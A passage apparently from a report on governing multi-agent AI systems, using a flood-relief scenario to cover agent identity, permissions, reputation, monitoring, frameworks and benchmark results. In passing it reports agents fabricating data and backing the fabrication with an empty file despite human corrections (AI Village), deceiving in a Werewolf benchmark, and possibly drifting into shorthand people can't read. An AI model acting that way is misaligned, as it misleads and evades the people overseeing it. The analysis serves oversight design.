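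The charity's agent could work at the relief centre under any of these. The charity might hand its boats and agent over to the county for the emergency, or it might sign an agreement with the county on landing slots, records and disputes. Or the agent might simply start sending messages, as it did on day two.

| Question | The county runs the agent | The county and the charity have an agreement | There is no agreement |
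|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the agent? | The county | The charity; the county can shut it out of shared systems | The charity; the county can only refuse to deal with it |
| Who can change the rules it follows? | The county | Both, by the agreed procedure | The charity; the county can only set conditions for dealing with it |
| Who can trace a missed transfer? | The county, from its own logs | Both, if they join their records | Each side sees only its own part |

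An organisation chooses its tier by deciding where to use its agents, but it can move to another tier without noticing. Suppose the county builds a web form for residents who need help, and some residents have personal agents fill it in. The county is now dealing with agents it doesn't control, through a form it tested only with people.

In mid-2026, the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted mostly used agents for internal work or for narrow customer-facing tasks. Few had deliberately connected several agents. Much of what follows about the federated and open tiers therefore rests on experiments, early products and reasoning rather than long experience.

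### What the county needs to know about an outside agent

The county knows its own agents because it set them up. It knows a partner's agent through their agreement, and a stranger's only through its behaviour. A hostile agent can fake good behaviour until the stakes are high enough. Knowing less about other parties' agents affects attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation, four practices that Reid and colleagues consider under particular stress.

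Attribution means working out which agents caused an outcome and for whom they were acting. In the case of the residents left waiting by the river after the boat's engine failed, an investigator could follow one set of logs from the engine failure to the truck's departure if the county ran every agent. If the charity runs its own agent, the county's records end with the last message the county received, and the engine report is in the charity's files. The two sides can join their records if they use common identifiers and each signs its part cryptographically. A signature shows that the charity vouched for its record and that nobody has altered it since, but the record may still be false. If an agent is unknown, the county may have only a name, and the agent could return under a different one. Even complete records don't always identify a culprit, because harm can result from many individually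 reasonable actions.

Authorisation means making sure that an agent has its principal's permission for what it does. The other party needs to know what the agent is allowed to do when it commits. In one of the report's examples, a buyer lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on computer hardware, then cuts the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a deal above $10,000. Somebody could probably cancel the order within one organisation, but a seller in another organisation may already have shipped the goods. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that both agents restate the terms before committing and that deals take effect only after a delay. In an open environment, the seller may have only the agent's word that it has a budget at all.

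To oversee agents, people have to be able to see what they are doing and step in. A group that spans several organisations can miss a problem even if each organisation watches its own agents carefully. Suppose a shared landing site has ten slots, and the agents of four organisations each hold back two for emergencies. Eight slots stand empty, but each organisation sees only its own two sensible reservations. A shared booking system would reveal the pattern, but in an open environment there may be no system that all the agents use. The agents may also drift into a shorthand that people can't read, and nobody has the authority to forbid it.

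Evaluation means establishing whether the agents are fit for their purpose, which requires some idea of how they will behave in new situations. The county can run copies of all its own agents together in a test environment. It can invite the charity to a joint test, but if the charity refuses, the county has to guess how the charity's agent behaves and build an imitation. Although one example is enough to prove that an outside agent can do something, no number of tests can prove that it can't if it has a reason to hide the ability. Agents are also poor at spotting deception. In a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, although competent human players win about equally often on either side.

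### Identity and permission

Nearly all the proposed remedies depend on being able to identify each agent. An issuer first checks who operates an agent, then signs a credential that ties the agent's identifier to that operator. When the charity's agent offers a boat, the county's software checks the signature to confirm that the charity is responsible for the offer. Fisher and Galluzzo (2026), in *Back to the Future*, a post for the US standards agency NIST, argue that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system operating them. They report that many vendors are already building registries for this purpose.

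An identifier can refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it, and standards groups have not always distinguished the two. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that knowing which software made a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it. Learning that a request came from a well-known agent product wouldn't help the county much if anyone can run a copy.

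Credentials of this kind already have mature technical standards, but according to Reid and colleagues, the open environment lacks an issuer that most people trust. They compare this with website security before Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that made encrypted connections nearly universal. Nobody runs an equivalent for agents, and no organisation has both the standing and the funding to start one.

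Identifying agents can also reduce their users' privacy. If several services can link an agent's actions to one person, they may learn that person's goals as well as their actions. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and lets them attend a job interview without their employer finding out. One possible answer is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the facts behind it. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) explores this approach, which in principle would let an agent prove that it meets a policy without disclosing everything about its user.

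Permission needs a separate mechanism. The charity might allow its agent to use two boats until six o'clock, and that agent might let a helper use one boat until four. Each step narrows the permission, and the software checks it again at every important action. This guards against the confused deputy, an agent that has a permission and uses it for another agent that doesn't. For example, an agent with no right to release medicine might ask the supplies agent to do it, and the supplies agent might release it without checking that anybody had approved the request.

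Withdrawing permission is harder than granting it, because the issuer may not know everyone who might rely on the credential. Current decentralised systems deal with this by making credentials expire quickly. If the charity cancels a 24-hour credential at a random moment, it remains usable for another 12 hours on average. A one-hour credential remains usable for only 30 minutes on average, which is safer on an ordinary day, but the agent has to renew it 120 times over a five-day flood. If the network fails for two hours during the flood, about 8% of agents with 24-hour credentials lose access, but every agent with a one-hour credential does, which could stop the boats.

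Payment companies have gone furthest in putting agent identity and permission systems into use. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some bank customers authorise an agent to buy things for them and shows the shop and the banks that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar systems around the same time. These systems work partly because the companies already set terms for the shops and banks involved, whereas nobody can set terms for every agent on the internet.

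### Reputation, incident records and monitoring

A reputation system collects reports of how an agent has behaved and shows them to others. Its main weakness is that identities can be easy to create. Suppose a boat owner's agent has 20 genuine ratings, 12 of them good, for a score of 60%. The owner registers 80 more agents, each of which gives the first a good rating, and the score rises to 92%. Researchers call this a Sybil attack. If every identity names its principal, the system can link the 80 agents to the boat owner and exclude their ratings. Resisting fake praise may therefore require the same links between agents and people that threaten privacy.

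A person who runs many agents can make one opinion look like the view of a crowd. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly one person for every 88 agents. Some of those people may have had good reasons for running many agents, but a reputation system that counted each agent as an independent witness would be badly misled. Language models that combine agents' reports about one another also tend to give praise more weight than criticism. Reid and colleagues write that no reputation system in use in August 2026 solved both problems.

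Shared incident records would let organisations learn from each other's failures. Several public databases exist, including the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD. They mostly record harms that have already become public, so they miss the smaller failures that organisations find and fix privately. Organisations have little reason to report these, because publishing them could embarrass the organisation or expose customers' data.

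A case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace, suggests what such records leave out. In 2025, an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A company would probably have recorded this as wasted time, and nobody outside would have heard of it. The experiment's operator eventually banned o3 for repeatedly making things up, but could do so only on its own platform.

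Population-level monitoring detects patterns across many agents that don't appear in any single agent's log. One study found that profit margins rose by about 36% at German petrol stations with one or two competitors after they adopted pricing algorithms, which weren't language models and had no direct way to communicate. Inspecting one station's software might reveal nothing wrong, but a monitor that tracked every station's prices could detect that they were moving together. It could also trigger a circuit breaker, an automatic pause like those that stock exchanges use.

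Such monitoring needs data from competitors and could become a form of surveillance. One way to limit this is to share patterns instead of customer records, as 13 banks did to improve their fraud detection in a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift. But Swift is an intermediary between its members, and no operator has that position in an open environment. Reid and colleagues say it's unclear whether an operator that halted activity across several platforms would be legally protected if the interruption caused losses.

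### Central control, agreements or many authorities

The strongest argument for a central authority is that it could do things volunteers can't. A single registry could refuse to register the same operator 80 times under different names, withdraw an identity everywhere at once, and require organisations to report failures they would prefer to hide. But it would also hold a record of what many people do through their agents, and a fault in it could affect everyone. Because agents act across borders, several governments would also have to accept its authority.

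Federated agreements can work without a world authority. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and is routine because both countries follow common rules. Members of an agreement can also write terms that suit their work and exclude anyone who breaks them. Agreements do less for people outside them. If sellers in an online market let their agents keep prices high, the sellers gain and their customers pay more, so the sellers may have little reason to enforce their own rule against it. Agreements also take time to reach, so they may not cover helpers who arrive unexpectedly during a flood.

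In what Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance, many authorities overlap, and agents and their operators choose which registries and standards to adopt. No single failure disables the whole system, and different places can try different rules. However, the system covers only those who join, and an agent barred from one registry may find another that accepts it. Agents may also come to shape the infrastructure meant to check them. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found that, among public servers that supply tools to agents, the share showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. If agents also supply most of the reviews and listings, a registry may partly reflect their judgement of one another.

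The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* introduces proposals from a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. The memo, published in September 2026, calls for standard agent identities and model registries, tests of how agents interact, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability and insurance. Identity and reporting work best with wide coverage, which favours some central organisation, but insurers, courts and public buyers can each apply pressure separately. The memo therefore combines elements of all three approaches. The foundation's announcement of a follow-up seminar, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), still listed who should carry out each action as a question to discuss.

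*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why central control over individual agents wouldn't be enough. Groups of agents can fail through miscoordination when they share a goal, conflict when their goals differ, and collusion when they ought to compete. A regulator that certified agents one at a time could approve both the county's and the charity's, which could still clash over the landing place. Hammond and colleagues want tests of agents in groups, infrastructure for agents, liability rules, and restrictions on some development and deployment. They are hopeful partly because AI governance often already involves many parties.

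This suggests dividing the work by function, although none of it is experimental evidence that one arrangement works better than another. Withdrawing an identity is useful only if everyone who relies on it finds out, so it requires central services or registries that recognise one another's decisions. The county and the charity know more about the landing place than any national body, so they should set its rules, with some protection for residents who have no agent and no vote. An agent's operator and whoever runs the systems it uses must have the power to stop it, because nobody else can act fast enough.

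### What standards bodies and governments had agreed by December 2026

Much of the existing technology for permissions uses OAuth, a standard that lets someone give an app access to, say, a calendar without handing over a password. The group that maintains OAuth is part of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) describes the group re-examining its assumptions in the autumn because software agents now act with less direct human involvement. The group was discussing several proposals but had not accepted them as standards.

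The proposals overlap confusingly. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, Flanagan (2026) found two independent proposals called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other now informs work at the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards. Another IETF group is working on a third proposal, an identity management system for AI. Work on tracing what agents have done is at an earlier stage. The agenda for an auditing session at the IETF's November meeting allotted half an hour to discussing what a new group should cover and excluded presentations of solutions.

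NIST was also still working on the basics of agent identity. In February, its cybersecurity centre, NCCoE, asked in the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST in March that people and agents expect finely detailed control from identity systems that are still maturing. In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) as a non-binding blog post. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the US government itself had no unified way to establish agents' identities across its agencies.

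Organisations could find more help with their own agents. Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January, and Australia's cybersecurity agency issued guidance with its Five Eyes intelligence partners. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) in March. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform Nvidia released in September with controls on agents' identity and authority. A county that adopted all of these measures would still gain no power over the charity's agent.

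The county still needs the charity's consent for that, which is easiest to get before a flood. Existing technology would support an agreement that gives the charity's agent a short-lived credential, has both sides sign a shared log, and limits which slots the agent can book. The agreement should also name a person at the charity who can stop the agent at any hour, and specify what happens to the boats when that person does.

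## What existing multi-agent frameworks provide

An agreement between the county and the charity also needs software that can carry it out. Developers build groups of agents with frameworks, which can be formal models, software libraries or protocols. To support a group like the one at the relief centre, a framework has to help its members do six things:

1. Notice change, such as a closed bridge or an agent whose latest update has altered its behaviour.
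2. Admit newcomers, and record what each can do and for whom it acts.
3. Keep common ground current, so that everyone who relies on a fact learns when it stops being true.
4. Revise joint plans, and tell the members whose work the revision affects.
5. Pass control among several people, for example from the dispatcher to the medic when the dispatcher doesn't answer.
6. Change the rules with authority, so that a new priority binds the group only if someone entitled to set it has approved it.

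### What the formal models take as fixed

Researchers often describe a team with incomplete information as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. This extends the Markov decision process from one decision-maker to several agents and specifies what each agent is likely to observe. The team shares one reward. A solution gives each agent a policy that uses only that agent's past observations.

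The designer fixes all of this in advance. The model can handle the bridge closing if "bridge closed" is one of the listed states, and the switch from food to evacuation if the designer included both priorities. But the standard model cannot represent a new agent, or a charity with its own goals.

Planning again after a change is also hard. Suppose each agent chooses between two actions five times and sees one of two signals after each choice. Its policy must specify an action for every sequence of signals it could have seen before a choice, and there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 such sequences. That gives 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, possible policies for one agent and more than four billion billion combinations for two.

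Reinforcement learning finds good policies through practice instead of checking every possible policy. In a common approach, centralised training with decentralised execution, agents practise in a simulator where the training program has access to everyone's observations and actions. Many methods use this information to train a critic, a network that estimates how good combinations of actions are. After training, the agents work without the critic, and each uses only its own observations.

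A critic that takes both choices as input reduces the problem of a partner whose behavior changes, but only during training. In the depot example, the value of sending trucks to A depended on how often the dispatcher picked A. The critic doesn't have to average over her habits, because sending trucks to A succeeds when she picks A and fails when she picks B, however often she picks each.

Other methods divide the team's expected reward into one part per agent, so that each agent can pick its best action alone. The simplest version adds the parts together, and it can't represent even the two depots. Suppose a match is worth 1 and a mismatch 0. The parts for A with A must add up to 1, and so must those for B with B, for a total of 2. But the same four parts also make up the two mismatches, which must total 0. Later methods combine the parts more flexibly.

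Centralised training also requires someone to put all the agents in one simulator. The county could do this with its own two agents, but would need the charity's cooperation to include the third. The training may also not prepare the agents for partners or tasks that differ from those in the simulator.

Game theory allows members to have different goals. A game lists the players, their options, what they know and what each gains from every combination of choices. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. At the landing place, "county first, charity waits" and "charity first, county waits" can both be equilibria, and the Nash equilibrium concept doesn't determine which to choose. A larger game could include newcomers or a vote on who goes first, but someone would have to specify the possible newcomers and the voting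 procedure.

### Two proposals for more adaptive frameworks

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures*, argue that such models don't suit roads or power grids, where different companies' agents keep learning after release. They object that the models give agents fixed objectives and are solved for a stable outcome, and that designers decide beforehand whether agents cooperate or compete. They also object that coordination relies on algorithms designed for the whole group, although each company designs only its own agents, and that the computation grows exponentially with group size.

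In their alternative, agents adjust their goals to protocols that evolve. If Jᵢ is agent i's original goal and Hᵢ measures how much of a shared resource it hoards, a simple protocol changes the goal to Jᵢ − αHᵢ. With α = 2, an agent that gains 5 points by holding three spare landing slots would lose 6, so it would do better to release them. The protocol, P, changes over time according to

dP/dt = −γ(P − P*)

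where P* is the equilibrium protocol and γ sets the speed of adjustment. If γ is 0.5 per hour, the gap between P and P* halves about every 1.4 hours. The equation therefore relies on a stable outcome, which is one of the things that Li and colleagues criticise in existing models. They add that protocols may never converge, but with a positive γ and a fixed P*, this equation always does.

If P* moves at a steady rate v, the protocol ends up trailing it by v/γ. Suppose the penalty needed to deter queue-jumping at the landing place rises by 8 minutes every hour. With γ at 0.5, the actual penalty would settle 16 minutes too low and stay there for as long as the queue kept growing.

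Research on open systems has also relaxed some of the assumptions the paper criticises. PLATO handles changing numbers of agents and tasks, the MOASEI competition tests such methods, and ad hoc teamwork does not require agents to agree in advance. The paper's objection about separate companies is stronger, because PLATO's agents still trained together.

The paper has two illustrative cases and no experiment. In one, self-driving cars learn how closely to follow each other partly through minor collisions. Few road authorities would allow this outside a simulator. Li and colleagues recognise that an agent that revises its own goals needs a standard for telling an improvement from a mistake. At the relief centre, that standard would have to come from the people with authority over the goals.

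Wu and Or (2025) instead argue, in *Towards Open Complex Human–AI Agents Collaboration System for Problem-Solving and Knowledge Management*, that studies of people working with AI agents lack a common theory. Their proposed architecture, HE²-Net, represents the collaboration as a Petri net, a diagram for analysing processes with parallel steps. Its "places" hold markers, and a step can happen only when every place leading into it has one. For the three o'clock transfer, boarding would need one marker for the truck's arrival and another for a working boat. If the engine fails, the boat's marker disappears and the diagram shows that boarding is blocked.

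The architecture has three layers. The lowest carries out tasks, the middle covers collaboration between people and agents, and the top oversees how the other two work. It also has two feedback loops, one to correct the work and one to reconsider how the system pursues its goals. For example, replacing a broken boat would belong to the first loop, and prioritizing evacuation over food would belong to the second.

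This separates revising a plan from changing its purpose, a distinction most software doesn't make. Wu and Or also object to an evaluation scheme that sorts collaborations into human-led, AI-led and shared, because a group can move between these as its tasks and expertise change. But HE²-Net is a conceptual proposal, and they support it with a review of existing work, including many medical cases, not an experiment. A Petri net also blocks only the steps whose conditions someone has written into it, so someone would still have to redraw the diagram to handle an unforeseen problem.

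### What the software enforces

In working software, a rule can be in the code or in a prompt. Suppose the supplies agent must not release medicine until the medic has confirmed the patient. The rule can go in the agent's prompt, and a good model will usually comply. Alternatively, the release tool can reject every request that has no confirmation on file, which enforces the rule whether or not the model complies.

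Agent platforms from around 2000, such as JADE, kept most coordination in code. Agents registered their services in a directory, where others could look them up or ask to be notified of new ones. Messages had standard labels such as "request", "propose" and "inform", and the platform supplied ready-made protocols, including the contract net. Electronic institutions could add roles and sanctions. A newcomer could join fairly easily if it used the same formats and vocabulary, but programmers had to decide in advance how each agent would respond to each message.

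Today's orchestration libraries connect language-model agents. AutoGen arranges them in conversations, CrewAI gives them roles, and LangGraph lets a developer define a graph of steps and which steps can follow each one. The developer's code controls which tools each agent can call. LangGraph can also pause at a checkpoint until a person responds.

Roles in multi-agent libraries depend heavily on prompts, and telling an agent to be a careful reviewer doesn't ensure that it reviews anything. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) points out that these libraries typically don't guarantee that a run will end or that agents will keep to their roles.

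Coding-agent teams supply more of the coordination themselves. According to Morph's *Claude Code Agent Teams*, the software behind Claude Code's agent teams locks each task while an agent claims it and releases a dependent task once its prerequisites are complete. The session that creates a team leads it for as long as the team exists. Teammates load the same project files but don't inherit the lead's conversation, so if a user tells the lead that the priority has changed, the others will know only if the lead tells them. Anthropic warns that the feature has known limitations in resuming sessions and coordinating tasks.

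A task list can't ensure that agents act on what they tell one another. *AECP* (2026) cites three recurring failures in joint coding from an earlier benchmark, CooperBench: agents ignored a partner's stated plans, didn't make changes they had promised, or never shared information needed for a joint decision. *AECP* proposes recording commitments and checking the finished code against them. This would make part of the duty in a joint commitment enforceable, but only for promises that software can check.

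Some coding agents may have no information about their teammates. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies two programmers who each give their own agent a separate request. By default, each agent sees only its own request. The final code has to satisfy both requests, and a lead can't coordinate the work if nobody has appointed one.

Protocols let agents and tools from different makers communicate. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, mainly connects agents to tools and data. In July 2026, the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits and announced a stateless redesign, in which each request carries the information needed to process it. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, a server that needs to remember something between requests now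 issues a handle, an explicit reference that the agent sends back with later requests.

At the relief centre, an agent that books a landing slot could receive a handle for the booking and use it in a later request to change the slot. The protocol no longer keeps a session linking the two requests, so the booking system must hold any shared record of who has booked what. Someone also has to make sure the agents check that record.

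MCP also has a feature called elicitation, which lets a server ask the user for information during a task (Model Context Protocol, 2025, June changelog). Elicitation doesn't determine which of several people has the right to answer. The project later adopted a formal governance structure (Model Context Protocol, 2025, November changelog), but this covers changes to MCP itself and doesn't give a team that uses MCP a procedure for changing its own rules.

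A2A, which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to other agents. An agent publishes a card that describes its skills and how to reach it, and tasks have standard states such as "working", "input required" and "failed". The charity's agent could therefore find the county's agent and report in a standard form that the boat transfer had failed. But the protocol can't make the agent report the failure when it discovers the engine trouble. Proving who is behind a card also requires identity systems that are still under development.

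Agents in a shared workspace coordinate through the things they work on. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a workspace as an environment of linked files, applications, records, messages, tasks and other actors. Agents' actions and outside events change this environment. The paper uses "work openness" to mean how much an agent must discover about the objects, interfaces and rules after it starts. A workspace can be open in this sense even if nobody joins or leaves.

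*SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) shows how permissions can divide a shared workspace. Each user's agent can read that user's private files and use only the tools assigned to it. All agents can read the shared code, but only the implementer agent can change it. The scenario also specifies who asks whom for review, approval or testing. Software can enforce the file permissions but can't ensure that a review is thoughtful. The silent teams in the MAMUBench clinic showed that a workspace can be useful even without messaging.

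### Is orchestration governance?

Pan and Hou (2026) argue in *Beyond Autonomy* that orchestration isn't governance. They write that an agent in AutoGen, CrewAI or LangGraph "should" follow a limit, but nothing physically stops it from bypassing that limit. Their example is an agent that has to update one brand's training materials but also changes another brand's.

Their alternative is a gateway that every action must pass through. It checks whether the request has the right form, whether the user has permission, whether the action stays within its assigned scope, how risky it is, and whether it repeats an earlier one. A medium- or high-risk action stays paused until a person confirms it, even if the system restarts. Separate agents propose and review changes, so no agent can do both.

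Pan and Hou report that 88.9% of tasks on their own commercial platform succeeded and that in 0.5% a risky action went wrong without review. They also report that matching the amount of review to the risk cut delays by 46.8% and running costs by 58.2% compared with applying every check to every task. That comparison is with another setting of their own system, so the figures don't show how a carefully configured rival would have performed.

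Existing libraries can enforce some limits on agents. A LangGraph checkpoint stops a run in code, and an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have, whatever its prompt says. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes orchestration as the part of a system that handles routing, permissions, approvals and records while agents work. Orchestration can carry out some governance requirements, namely those that software can judge from the information available at the time.

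For example, a gateway can check that the dispatcher approved cancelling a food delivery and, if the county has recorded her powers, that she was allowed to approve it. The gateway can't decide whether the county should have given her that power, or whether the families the charity serves should have had a say.

Other reviews of the software support this division. *Agent Contracts* (2026) compares eight frameworks and finds that they have operational controls, but no formal layer that combines budgets, deadlines and success criteria or stops agents from delegating more resources than they have. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) notes that several frameworks let developers insert checks, but that the policies are usually written into application code. Anyone who can edit that code can then change the group's rules, even if the group hasn't authorized them to.

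The table rates what each family offers for the six requirements. "Extra work" means developers could build the function from parts the framework supplies, and "absent" means they would need another model or system.

| Framework | Notice change | Admit newcomers | Keep common ground current | Revise joint plans | Pass control among people | Change rules with authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
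| Decentralised decision processes, including centralised training | Extra work | Extra work | Extra work | Extra work | Absent | Absent |
| Game theory | Extra work | Extra work | Extra work | Extra work | Extra work | Extra work |
| Classical platforms, including electronic institutions | Extra work | Built in | Extra work | Extra work | Extra work | Extra work |
| Orchestration libraries | Extra work | Extra work | Extra work | Extra work | Extra work | Absent |
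| Coding-agent teams | Extra work | Extra work | Built in | Built in | Extra work | Absent |
| MCP and A2A | Extra work | Built in | Extra work | Extra work | Extra work | Absent |
| Shared workspaces | Built in | Built in | Built in | Extra work | Extra work | Extra work |

Even the built-in functions are limited. A shared workspace shows changes to its records, but it won't show the loose post at the landing place until somebody records it. A coding team's lead can start new teammates and reassign tasks, but admitting another organisation's agent takes more work. The team's task list shows everyone which jobs are finished, but not why a priority changed.

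No family of frameworks has a built-in way to pass control among several people. Most of the software can ask a person for approval, but the group has to specify which person, how long to wait and who decides if nobody answers. The decision processes don't represent authority, because a team with one fixed reward has no disagreements for authority to settle. Workspaces come closest to supporting rule changes, since administrators can already change permissions. A group could build a proper procedure on this by deciding who the administrators answer to.

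### How well multi-agent systems perform

Most evaluations are narrower than these six requirements. They compare groups of agents with single agents on tasks whose goals and rules don't change. Other studies catalog how groups of agents fail.

The best known of these is MAST, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that they examined records of more than 1,600 runs from seven frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. Some come from the system's design, such as unclear roles. Others are breakdowns between agents, such as conflicting objectives or different understandings of the current state. The rest are missing or inadequate checks on the result. These failures closely match problems at the relief centre, but the runs largely used models released in 2023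 and 2024, such as GPT-4o, and the mix of failures may differ in newer models.

MAST can label failures after they happen, but it can't predict them from a system's design. A fault it labels also may not have caused the run to fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's categories to newer models and found that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Some repetition may be part of exploring a problem.

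The results of such a catalogue also depend on the agents' tasks. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 specific types of failure, and poor information sharing was among the rarest. It was the main problem in hidden-profile tasks.

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent. The researchers rebuilt all six in a common test environment, BenchAgent, and ran everything on GPT-4.1. The main test had 3,302 problems from ten benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and reading, with three runs of each system. A separate test, GAIA, had 165 tasks that required searching, reading files and using tools.

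| System | Correct on the ten benchmarks | Text processed per problem (single agent = 1) | Correct on GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 1 | 37.6% |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 | 36.4% |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 | 38.2% |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 | 37.0% |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 | 46.7% |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 | 39.4% |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 | 35.8% |

Only EvoAgent beat the single agent on the ten benchmarks. Three systems beat it on GAIA, but CAMEL led by three tasks and ChatEval by one, in a single run. With another model, Qwen3-32B, none of the six systems beat the single agent on GAIA.

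Some groups of agents changed correct answers to wrong ones. In 371 mathematics problems from one ChatEval run, 36 initially correct answers ended up wrong, while only six initially wrong answers ended up right. The averages also obscure large differences between tasks. ChatEval scored 85% on a test of following instructions, where the single agent scored 63%, but only 4% on a mathematics contest, where the single agent scored 49%.

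The surrounding software may matter as much as the number of agents. In a supplementary test, a Claude Code workflow that created agents as it went, also using GPT-4.1, scored 66.7% on GAIA while processing about a ninth as much text as the single agent. The workflow ran under different conditions, so Fu and colleagues can't say what produced the gain.

Google Research examined which tasks benefit from more agents. The researchers tested five arrangements: a single agent, independent agents whose work a program simply joined together, agents under an orchestrator, agents that debated as equals, and a hybrid of the last two. They covered 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave each arrangement the same tools and computing budget.

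On financial analysis, an orchestrated group scored 63%, against 35% for a single agent, a relative gain of 81%. Financial research is easy to divide, since one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. On planning tasks in Minecraft, all the groups did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. In one task, the single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted a wall. The orchestrated group used up its budget on unnecessary work, with one agent researching the recipe and another checking materials that everyone could already see.

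From these results, Google Research derived a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. In its statistical model, the benefit of more agents is 0.040 − 0.236x, where x is the single agent's score in standard deviations above average. The benefit reaches zero at x = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%.

The threshold is less certain than the formula suggests. The term with x is no longer statistically significant after correcting for many of the runs being related, and the full model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. The study's error amplification figures, 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times for orchestrated ones, estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as for a single agent.

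None of those tasks involved a user. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule in about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. In the multi-agent system, one agent talked to the customer, another used the database and a third advised on company policy. This system did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it was behind by an average of 28 percentage points.

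In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the group lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a limit on computation, it at best tied while generating 5.5 times as much text. However, the agent that planned the work couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of its orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't rerun the full experiment with it. The result is therefore good evidence against this design, but weaker evidence against groups of agents in customer service generally.

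In *ST-Bench* (2026), nine of ten multi-agent configurations beat a single GPT-5 agent on 492 scientific data analysis queries. The single agent scored 11 out of 100, and the best configuration scored 32. The multi-agent configurations did better mainly because they produced usable results for more queries. When they produced a result, the best ones met about the same share of the scientific targets as the single agent.

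These comparisons could help the county decide whether to merge its own routing and supplies agents. Planning truck routes and tracking stock are partly separate jobs, like reading filings and following the news, but loading a truck depends on both. The charity's agent will stay separate no matter how well a single agent performs, because it answers to a different organization.
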